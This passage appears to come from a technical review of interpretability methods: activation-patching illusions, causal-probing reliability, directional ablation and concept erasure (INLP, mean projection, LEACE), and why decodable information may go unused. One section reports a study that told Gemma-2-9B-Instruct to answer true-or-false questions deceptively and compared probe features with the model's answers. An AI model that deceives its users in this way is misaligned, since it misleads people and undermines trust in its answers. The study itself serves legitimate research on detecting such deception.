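Suppose a component of the model has two dimensions. The first is 2 for perimeter problems and −2 for area problems, but it is disconnected from the output because it has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant because it is 0 for both kinds of problem, but setting it to 2 would make the model write a perimeter equation. So this component plays no part in choosing the equation.

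Now patch from a perimeter problem, $a = (2, 0)$, into an area problem, $b = (-2, 0)$, along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched vector is

$$b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v = (-2, 0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 2)$$

The model now writes a perimeter equation. The difference between the two problems in the disconnected dimension has activated the dormant dimension, which neither problem activates by itself. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output could easily find this diagonal, and a researcher could then mistake it for the representation of "perimeter".

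Replacing the whole vector is a useful check. It turns $(-2, 0)$ into $(2, 0)$, which doesn't change the answer. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole vector doesn't, the direction is suspect.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". A direction inside one MLP appeared to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task. They doubt the alternative explanation that the MLP contains two real representations of the order whose effects normally cancel out, because their results suggest that directions like this one exist in many MLPs.

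Patching inside an MLP is especially risky because many directions there are disconnected. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on what follows. Patching the residual stream is less risky, and Makelov and colleagues found a direction there that passed further tests of its role in the task.

The steering experiments above all changed the residual stream, so this particular illusion is less likely to explain their results. A strong steering intervention can still move the hidden state to values that never occur in normal runs and activate something dormant. Testing several strengths and comparing them with the normal range helps detect this.

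### Why interventions need their own data

An intervention can also fail to change the hidden state as intended, or change other properties at the same time. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems. Completeness is how fully the intervention changes the target property. Selectivity is how little it changes other properties, which isn't the same as Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Reliability combines them:

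$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. Doing nothing leaves every other property intact, but its reliability is low because its completeness is low.

To measure these, Canby and colleagues used one set of probes to carry out the interventions and another to evaluate them. If the same probe did both, an intervention that changes a hidden state until the probe outputs the desired answer would always be scored as successful. They trained the intervention probes on 40% of their sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, and used the remaining 20% for the final test.

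Their task was verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the number of the subject ("boy") determines the verb form, and the number of the nearby noun ("keys") should have no effect. They selected validation data in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent. Otherwise, a validation probe for the subject's number might partly rely on the other noun's number, which would make selectivity hard to measure.

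None of the methods tested was reliable at every layer, but the more reliable ones had larger effects on BERT's answers. Linear methods were more reliable in later layers, and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. If this also holds for Phi-2, a linear intervention at layer 8 could have a small effect because it changes the category only partially.

For the fence problem, a researcher could similarly divide the paraphrases into three groups, one to compute the steering vector, one to train the validation probes and choose the layer and strength, and one for the final count of perimeter equations. The validation data should also vary equation type independently of whether a "+" appears, since the two usually occur together.

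Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the same three-way split but don't need a probe for the intervention. To change a singular subject to a plural one, their method pushes the last layer's hidden state in the direction

$$w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$$

where each $w$ is a word's row in the output matrix. Subtracting the row for "is" guarantees that the gap between the two logits moves the right way. Pushing towards "are" alone could raise the score of "is" even more. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the method's reliability was 0.87 in Llama 3 8B and 0.89 in Pythia-70M. The best of the three probe-based methods scored 0.77 and 0.61.

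The separate validation probe makes these scores more credible as measurements of the hidden state. But the method derives its direction from the target words, so it changes the verb by design, as with Zhang's digits. At the last layer, a probe for the subject's number may also only be detecting which verb the model is about to write. High reliability there is therefore little evidence that the model uses a representation of the subject's number to choose the verb. Intervening at an earlier layer, with a vector derived from the subjects rather than the verbs, would test that more directly.

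## Does removing the represented information damage the model?

Removing represented information sometimes damages a model badly, which suggests that the model needed it. The best evidence concerns grammatical number, not relations. The most common removal method deletes a single direction from the hidden state. This usually leaves the information readable, so the size of the effect doesn't show whether the model needs the information.

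### Deleting one direction

Directional ablation takes a vector $w$ of length one, usually a probe's rescaled weights, and changes the hidden state to

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

The product $h \cdot w$ measures how far $h$ extends along $w$, so $h'$ has no component left in that direction. The later layers then run normally, and the researcher checks how much worse the model's answers have become.

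Researchers usually take a large drop in performance after ablation as evidence that the model needs the information, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Barez and colleagues accept that a substantial drop shows a causal contribution, but they don't accept that a drop near zero shows the information is unnecessary, because the model may hold redundant copies of it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither result is evidence about whether the model needs the information unless the ablation has removed it.

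Ablating the direction that a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the hidden state. For example, let $y$ be 1 for perimeter equations and 0 for area equations, and suppose that the model stores it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads only the first dimension, then $w = (1, 0)$, and ablation gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on $h'$ can read the category perfectly from the second dimension. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first dimension, and doesn't change if they read the second. A collapse would show that the model uses the first copy, but neither result shows how the model performs without the category, because the second copy is still there.

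A probe that weighted both dimensions equally would have deleted both copies. What matters is the angle between $w$ and $d$, the difference between the average hidden states of the two categories. If their cosine similarity is $c$, ablation leaves a fraction

$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

of the length of $d$. In the example $c$ is 0.71, so 71% remains. At a similarity of 0.30, the median that Mehrafarin and Konstas found for their probes, ablation would leave about 95% of the difference in place.

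### Three ways to erase a category

Erasure methods try to remove enough of the hidden state that no linear probe can recover the category. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats directional ablation:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the category from the hidden states.
2. Project the classifier's weight vectors out of every hidden state.
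3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than always naming the most common category.
4. Combine all the projections into one, and apply it while the model runs.

Mean projection replaces the trained classifiers with averages. For each category $i$ it computes

$$w_i = u_i - u_r$$

where $u_i$ is the average hidden state of that category and $u_r$ the average of all the others. It then projects out all of these directions at once, which makes the categories' averages identical. The averages of $K$ categories differ in at most $K - 1$ dimensions, so removing perimeter, area and bound takes only two.

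If every category has the same average hidden state, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the hidden state. A linear probe's average scores for a category depend only on that category's average hidden state, so every category gets the same average scores. Because the probe's loss is convex, replacing the individual scores with these averages cannot increase the overall loss. The result holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages, so researchers still need to test it on new data.

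LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed, also makes the averages equal, but changes the hidden states as little as possible. For two categories it computes

$$h' = h - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The fraction estimates how far $h$ lies towards one category, taking into account noise that several dimensions share. LEACE then subtracts that multiple of $d$. Mean projection instead removes everything along $d$, including variation unrelated to the category.

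### What BERT forgets

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and has 12 layers with 768-dimensional hidden states. The researchers erased a property from the final hidden states and passed the result to the layer that predicts the word. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input, so the unmodified model predicted it correctly 94% of the time.

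Deleting many directions can harm a model whatever they contain. As a control, Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions. These are the results, with accuracies in per cent:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
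| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing this information did not damage BERT, which may have used it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by erasure (0.085), but with only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant.

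The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT as extra inputs and retrained the final step. Word accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so INLP must have removed other useful information along with grammatical role.

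Erased information can also reappear in later layers. Erasing the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of new probes on the layers after it by only 6 to 13 percentage points. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can apparently make some nonlinear traces linear again. Testing the edited layer alone therefore does not establish that the rest of the model had to work without the property.

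### Changing the eraser

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each kind of erasure, with the matching random control in brackets:

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
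| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

Erasing grammatical role with the newer methods lowered BERT's score by 15 or 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP. The newer methods removed 41 directions, while INLP removed 779. A probe for grammatical role still fell to 14.3% accuracy, close to the 11.4% from always guessing the most common role. Most of the damage in the INLP experiment must therefore have come from losing other information. BERT still seems to use grammatical role, because removing 41 random directions instead had almost no effect.

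For two of the three properties, removing random directions damaged BERT more than INLP did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link in these cases. But the random control removed too much. BERT's hidden state has only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions erases all of it. INLP's directions overlap more. In a version of the experiment with masked words, removing 738 INLP directions eliminated only 425 independent dimensions. A fair control would eliminate the same number of dimensions as INLP.

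Grammatical role was exactly as readable after mean projection as after LEACE, but mean projection did twice as much damage. The amount of damage therefore depends partly on the erasure method and doesn't directly measure how heavily the model relies on a property. The results come from single runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### Grammatical number in BERT

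*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that a model can't solve without information about the subject's grammatical number. Given "The boy that holds the keys [hidden verb] to the movies", BERT has to assign a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". Since BERT does this well, it must use the subject's number somewhere. The experiment investigates where, and whether BERT uses the same information that a linear probe finds.

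They erased number with INLP either from the subject or from the hidden verb, at one layer at a time. Layer 0 is the embedding. The table shows the drop in accuracy as a fraction, so 0.32 means 32 percentage points:

| Layer | Erased at the subject | Erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
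| 10 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Removing equally many random directions lowered performance by at most 0.06 at layer 0 and 0.01 elsewhere. BERT evidently uses the grammatical number encoded at the subject in its early layers, and by layer 9 it no longer relies on it there because other tokens have received it. Blocking the hidden verb's direct attention to the subject over several layers lowered performance by only about 10 points. Blocking every token's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points, so much of the information must travel through other words.

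Lasri and colleagues make this more convincing with another control, in which they swapped the directions. Removing the verbs' number directions from nouns had no effect, and removing the nouns' number directions from hidden verbs had little effect. The damage therefore depends on removing the directions that encode number for that kind of word.

A linear probe can decode the subject's number almost perfectly at every layer of BERT, but erasing that information in the last four layers has no effect. A researcher who tested only the subject's representation at layer 10 might have concluded that BERT doesn't use number. Similarly, finding no effect from erasing a relation at one token and layer doesn't show whether the model uses it elsewhere.

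### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested directional ablation systematically by training a new probe on the altered hidden states each time. The experiment used small networks with four layers and 128 dimensions, trained on three tasks:

- In the parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- In the permutation task, each token rearranges three objects, and the network reports which of six arrangements results.
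- In the bracket task, the network reports how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10.

The five architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state as it reads), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Four training runs of each architecture on each of the three tasks produced 60 networks.

After one direction was removed, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of them. In the transformer trained on brackets, the probe scored 1.000 before and after the removal, although the transformer lost about a third of its accuracy. For the parity and permutation networks, Jiang reports drops of at most 4.9%, but an appendix to the same paper gives 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The refit result doesn't depend on which figures are right.

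Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions. The damage is a relative drop,

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the network falls to chance. A refitted probe at chance would score 0.5 on parity and 0.167 on permutations:

| Network | Parity: refitted probe | Parity: relative drop | Permutations: refitted probe | Permutations: relative drop |
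|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.194 | 0.968 |
| Mamba | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.222 | 0.974 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.184 | 0.981 |
| LSTM | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.561 | 0.925 |
| GRU | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.349 | 0.853 |

Erasing many directions removed between 0.78 and 0.98 of the network's accuracy above chance in nine of the ten cases. With random subspaces of the same size, the loss was at most 0.039. These results suggest that the networks depend on these representations, which Jiang therefore calls "load-bearing", although deleting only one direction had suggested that they hardly matter.

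These results are weaker evidence of necessity than they seem. Only three of the ten cases reached chance in every run. In the LSTM trained on parity, a new probe was still 86% accurate after INLP had removed 100 of the 128 directions. By Jiang's own argument, the damage there shows only that the network can't use what remains, not that it needs the information.

The choice of layer is another problem. On parity and permutations, Jiang mostly erased the information from the last layer, and the probe's label was the answer the network had to give. Only a rescaling step and the output layer should come after that layer. The output layer is a linear classifier for the same label, so erasure that makes every linear classifier fail should make the output layer fail too, almost by definition. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model uses an intermediate representation, such as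 the equation type in a longer solution.

One Mamba network did keep its accuracy after a successful erasure. INLP removed 23 directions, and a refitted probe then scored 0.514 on parity. Rescaling a vector isn't a linear operation, so it may have made a nonlinear trace of parity readable to the output layer, but Jiang doesn't establish the cause.

The bracket task is a better test because the answer is already readable in the early layers. Removing 32 directions from the transformer's first layer lowered its score by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. The two Mamba networks lost 0.56 and 0.67, compared with at most 0.03 for random directions. In the recurrent networks, removing random directions also did noticeable damage (0.28 and 0.14). Even after 100 directions were removed, a new probe scored between 0.31 and 0.45 across the five networks, where chance is 0.09, so erasure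 was incomplete in all of them. These results are good evidence that the networks rely on the removed directions, but they don't show whether the networks could do the task without the information altogether.

### Larger models and the choice of layer

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, both with 768 dimensions. On parity, erasing up to 256 directions lowered Pythia's score by 0.71 and Mamba's by 0.89, while removing random subspaces lowered them by 0.02 and 0.01. On brackets, the difference was smaller in Pythia, where erasure lowered the score by 0.92 and random removal lowered it by 0.42.

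Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before using up the 256 directions. Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds, which is reasonable if removing the remaining information would cause further damage. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. Nonlinear traces may survive even a complete linear erasure. In four of the small-network cases, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered most. But this comparison was made before any erasure, so it can't rule out traces that remain once the linear information is gone.

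For the bracket task, Jiang ablated the probe's direction at every layer and compared the layer where the probe was most accurate with the layer where ablation did most damage:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |

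The difference between the most readable layer and the most sensitive layer is large in Mamba but doubtful in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-160M, the drop at layer 7 had a standard deviation of 19 points across four runs, and the probe was close to perfect from layer 6 onward, so calling layer 11 its best layer depends on tiny differences in accuracy. Jiang elsewhere uses a more sensible rule, taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. For Pythia-160M, this gives layers between 6 and 10, depending on the run, a range that includes layer 7. On parity and permutations, both peaks were at layer 11. These experiments show that a researcher can't assume the two layers coincide, but they don't establish that the layers generally differ.

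### Deleting the wrong direction, or from the wrong place

Converting a probe's weights from standardised units back to the model's own can produce a misleading direction. If two dimensions have standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.04, equal weights of 2 become (1, 50), which points almost entirely along the second dimension. Ablating this direction removes a dimension that hardly varies and leaves the first nearly intact, even though the probe used both equally. Skipping the conversion doesn't help, because the researcher would then remove a direction that the probe hadn't used.

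Jiang interprets a single-direction ablation only if the hidden states vary at least three times as much along the probe's direction as along random ones. In the pretrained Mamba on parity, this ratio averaged 1.0. Ablating the direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but INLP removed most of the model's accuracy, so the small effect of the ablation was not evidence that the representation was unused.

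A researcher can also train the probe on one set of vectors and then edit a different set. Each Mamba block returns its new output and the earlier residual stream separately, and the hidden state after the block is their sum. Saving only the residual stream gives the hidden state from one block earlier. The error was 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the model and over 90% at either end. In Pythia, the standard software option for saving hidden states returns the last one after a final normalisation, but an intervention on the last block changes it before normalisation.

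Neither mistake produces an error message. An earlier analysis suggested that no layer of the pretrained Mamba was sensitive to ablation, but Jiang traced this result to editing vectors that the probe had not been trained on. With the mistake corrected, ablation at layer 19 reduced performance by 46%. Using the same code to read and write the hidden state avoids the problem.

### A test for relation categories

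Parity, permutations and bracket depth all require a network to track a state that changes with each token. A relation category such as "perimeter equation" or "antonym" may not require this, so Jiang's results may not apply to it. Diera and Scherp removed sparse features but measured only the effect on their probe. Zhang, and Tehenan and colleagues, added vectors rather than removing information. None of these experiments tests whether a model needs the category.

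For the fence problem, a better test could work as follows:

1. Divide the paraphrases as for steering, with an extra group for testing the new probes.
2. Choose a layer well before the output, and use tokens that come before the equation.
3. Erase the differences between equation types with mean projection or LEACE. Do this at every token that may contain the category, with separate erasers for different kinds of token if necessary.
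4. Train new linear probes on the altered hidden states, at the edited layer and at later ones. Add a nonlinear probe to look for other traces.
5. Let the model write its solutions, and count both missing equations and incoherent text.
6. Repeat the experiment with random subspaces that have the same number of independent dimensions and similar variance, and with the subspace of an unrelated category.

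The refitted probes determine how to interpret the effect on the model:

| Refitted linear probes | Model's equations | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Still read the category | Get worse | The model relies on what the eraser deleted, but may not need the category |
| Still read the category | Stay the same | The test doesn't show whether the model uses the category |
| Score at the baseline | Get worse than in the controls | The model needs linearly readable information about the category at these tokens and layers |
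| Score at the baseline | Stay the same | The model can do without that information there, perhaps by using a nonlinear trace or another route |

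## Why can a model hold information that it does not act on?

Suppose a probe can read the equation type from a model's hidden states, but changing that information in the hidden states doesn't affect the model's output. The model may get its answer from somewhere else, such as a word in the prompt. The probe may rely on parts of the hidden state that later layers mostly don't use, or it may read information that the model has finished using. The model may also have the information but be unable to turn it into a correct answer in the format the question requires. Several of these explanations can be true at once, which makes them hard to test separately.

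### Another route to the answer

A model could write a perimeter equation by attending to the word "perimeter" in the prompt, even if a later token also encodes the equation type. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for this kind of shortcut in small transformers trained on balanced strings of brackets, such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type. The transformers had two layers, one attention head per layer and at most 64 dimensions. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

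The probes looked for two properties of the nesting. Depth is the number of open brackets (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting defines. In the 64-dimensional base model, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and only 0.35 for distance, so distance was barely decodable. Sharma and colleagues then deleted the probes' directions from the hidden state, and separately blocked single attention links:

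| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delete 2 directions of the distance probe | 0.000 |
| Delete 2 random directions | −0.197 |
| Delete 8 directions of the distance probe | −0.015 |
| Delete 8 random directions | −0.485 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
| Block attention to a random position | −0.014 |

The last two rows come from harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket. Deleting the depth directions had no effect in these versions.

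The blocking experiment is convincing. At a closing bracket, the second layer puts about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket, and when that attention is blocked, the model does no better than guessing. The ablations are much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use depth or distance. Sharma and colleagues don't report training new probes on the altered hidden states, so the information may still have been there. Their probes read the final layer, after attention has found the matching bracket, so ablating the directions there can't reveal earlier use. The accuracy measure also covers only closing brackets, while depth is more useful for other predictions, since a string can end only at depth 0 and no new bracket can open at the maximum depth.

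Another result from Sharma and colleagues suggests that these ablations fail to remove information the model needs. A logistic-regression probe identified the type of the most recent open bracket with 100% accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link. The output layer's only input is the final hidden state, so it must get the bracket type from there. If they ablated the direction in that state, most of the information about bracket type must have survived.

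They also removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to set its weights. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the decodable directions help compute the attention pattern, so even by their own account the model uses them. However, they report no comparison with random directions for this test, and removing random directions did a lot of damage elsewhere.

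The route that information takes through a model can also differ between training runs. Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of a similar transformer to match verbs to their subjects. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject lowered accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy dropped sharply only when they blocked this attention in both layers. An intervention that has no effect in one model may therefore have a large effect in another with the same architecture and training data.

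### Features the probe weights and the model ignores

Training a probe rewards it for predicting labels, whether or not later layers read the same parts of the hidden state. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two directly in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took a probe direction $w$ that separated true from false statements at layer 20 (AUROC 0.98), and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. For each feature $i$ they computed

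$$c_i = |w \cdot d_i|, \qquad A_i = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $f_i$ its activation, and $M$ the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The first score measures how strongly the feature moves the probe, and the second how strongly a small change in it moves the model's answer. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but still a small minority.

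Tiwari and colleagues then deleted various sets of 16 features and counted how many answers switched between "True" and "False":

| Features deleted | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest on the probe's list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest on the model's list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
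| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The probe's top features changed its output three times as much as the features on both its list and the model's, but they changed half as many of the model's answers. Some features therefore affect the probe more than the model. But the top features on the model's list changed even fewer answers, so that list is a poor guide to what the model uses, and a small overlap between the two lists is weak evidence about whether the probe relies on features the model uses.

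The biggest reason for doubt is that the probe's direction as a whole clearly affects the model. Deleting it changed 18.1% of the answers, slightly more than deleting any set of features in the table. Deleting features chosen by both their activity and their weight had nearly the same effect. The main problem therefore seems to be choosing features from the probe's weights alone, rather than the probe itself. These results all come from one layer of one model.

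It is also unclear what the shared features represent. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted them while the model judged 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so some imbalance was inevitable, but 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The features may encode a tendency to answer "True" more than information about the statement.

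The problem is worse for logistic regression. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe with several penalty strengths, and its training accuracy was always at least 98%. About 23 of its 30 most heavily weighted features were the same with the weakest penalty as with no penalty, but only about 4 were the same with the strongest. Diera and Scherp chose their relation features by a probe's weights, so a different penalty might have given them quite different features for antonymy or hypernymy.

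### Information left over after its last use

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, information stays there by default. Suppose layer 8 adds a vector $u$ at "=" in perimeter equations and $-u$ in area equations, and everything that later layers add is unrelated to the equation type. The average hidden states of the two categories then differ by $2u$ at every later layer:

$$\left(\bar{h}_8 + u + r\right) - \left(\bar{h}_8 - u + r\right) = 2u$$

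where $\bar{h}_8$ is what the two averages share at layer 8 and $r$ is the average of what the later layers add. A probe may be able to read the difference all the way to the end, even if the model last used it at layer 10. To remove it, some later layer would have to subtract it again, and training gives the model little reason to learn this if the leftover does no harm.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In BERT, erasing the subject's grammatical number did a lot of damage in earlier layers but had no effect in the last four, even though it was still readable there. In the bracket transformers, deleting the probes' directions after attention had been computed hardly mattered, which is a similar pattern if those directions help to compute attention. The failure to steer Phi-2 at layer 16 would also fit, but that experiment was too small to provide much evidence.

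An intervention late in the model can also fail because another token holds a second copy of the information that is still in use. Finding the last layer where the model uses the information would therefore require erasing every copy, one layer at a time.

Information can also become harder to decode in later layers. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed Pythia-1.4B for information stated earlier in the prompt. Probe accuracy was about 70% at the best layer but only 38% at the last one. The model predicts the next token directly from the last layer's output, so that output may have little room for other information.

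### Right in the probe, wrong in the answer

Ding and Zhang tested nine models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions about causes whose prompts contradict common sense. Probes recovered the answer that the prompt supports with 96.9% to 100% accuracy, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Larger models did hardly any better. A version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning had the same gap, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

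Ding and Zhang call this "Causal Tongue-Tie" and argue that the model has worked out the right answer but reverts to common sense in its stated answer. The results don't fit the claim about common sense well. A model that always gave the commonsense answer would get all of these questions wrong, not half of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also scored only 53.7% on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense, and three of the models answered "Yes" at least 95% of the time. It seems more likely that the answers hardly depended on the question.

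The probe may also be detecting the format of the question, because its label partly coincides with that format, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge. They place more trust in six families of prompts written to separate the label from the format. On these prompts, Qwen2.5-14B's probe and its yes-or-no answers were both right every time, so the data that best support the probe show no gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

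Three interventions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested whether the model uses the direction that distinguishes a question from its reversed version ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?"). All three changed the hidden state at layer 27, the last layer.

The projection test deleted this direction and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities still differed between the two versions. The KL divergence fell by 96.3%, while deleting a random direction left it almost unchanged. But the direction was chosen because the two hidden states differ most along it, and the last layer's output determines the probabilities, so deleting it was bound to make the probabilities more alike. Erasing the answer label with LEACE reduced the divergence by only 21.6%. Most of the difference between the two versions may therefore be unrelated to which answer is correct.

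The swap test changed only the hidden state's position along the direction, for instance to the average for commonsense questions. Accuracy changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The paper sensibly describes this as a lack of statistical power, since 80 questions are too few to detect changes smaller than about ten points. The swap was also a strange way to change an answer, because both sets of questions have a mixture of "Yes" and "No" answers, so moving the state from one set's average to the other's doesn't move it from one answer to the other.

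The patching test used 42 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. For each one, it replaced the last token's entire hidden state with that from a commonsense question the model had answered correctly. This gave the right answer in 24 cases, compared with 13 for states from randomly chosen questions. But only a rescaling step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so a patch there makes the model repeat the other question's answer. The 24 successes are the cases where that answer was correct for both questions.

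Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 26% to 99% when the answer format changed from yes/no, with "Yes" always correct, to a choice between two options, A and B, that stated the two causal directions. The correct option was always A, so a model that prefers A would also do well. Such a preference can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was below 40% when option A read "Yes, c causes e" and B read "No, c does not cause e". Presenting the options in both orders would show how much a preference for A contributed to the 99%.

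### The correct digit behind a wrong sum

Arithmetic is a cleaner case, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the prompt. In the additions that Sun and colleagues gave to Gemma 2 2B, probes at the "=" sign predicted the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, although the model had got half of the sums wrong. Even if a probe was right about every sum that the model solved, it must have been right about at least 80% of the others:

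$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$$

One of their probes projects the hidden state $x$ onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x)$$

One probe places the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock. It worked about as well as logistic regression, while a probe that predicted the digit as a single number on a straight line failed. So how the model stores digits affects whether a simple readout can recover them.

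The probe could succeed even if the model had not found the correct sum. Suppose the hidden state records only that a sum is close to 800. The model may put the boundary between a first digit of 7 and a first digit of 8 in slightly the wrong place, while a probe trained on the correct sums can learn the right place. Sun and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They also used their error detectors to choose which steps of a written solution the model should try again. This corrected at most 11% of the wrong steps, so the correct answers were evidently hard for the model to produce.

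Ravulapalli and Chadha show how a gap like this can occur without any loss of information. In a version of their example with yes-or-no answers, a model always gives "Yes" a score of 0. It gives "No" a score of −2 when the correct answer is yes, and −1 when the correct answer is no. The model always says "Yes" because the score for "No" never exceeds 0. A probe on its hidden states can be right every time, but so can anyone who checks whether the score for "No" is above −1.5. The output scores therefore contain the correct answer, but the model uses the wrong threshold. For the causal questions and the sums, researchers could test for this by training a second probe on the model's scores for the possible answers.

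Ravulapalli and Chadha compared two probes on the errors of Pythia-1.4B. A probe on the final hidden state was right 14.0% of the time, and one on the model's scores 18.1%, with almost equal losses. They found no sign that information disappears between the hidden state and the scores. But guessing among the six answers mentioned in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither probe could reliably read the answer. Both were trained on only about 20 examples per answer and were tested on new wording.

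### How the gap grows during training

In Ravulapalli and Chadha's main experiments, each prompt assigned tasks to six names, continued with some irrelevant text, and then asked for the task of one name. EleutherAI has published versions of the Pythia models from many points in their training, so the same test could follow one model as it learned. These are the results for Pythia-1.4B on 400 prompts at each point:

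| Training step | Wrong answers | Probe right on these |
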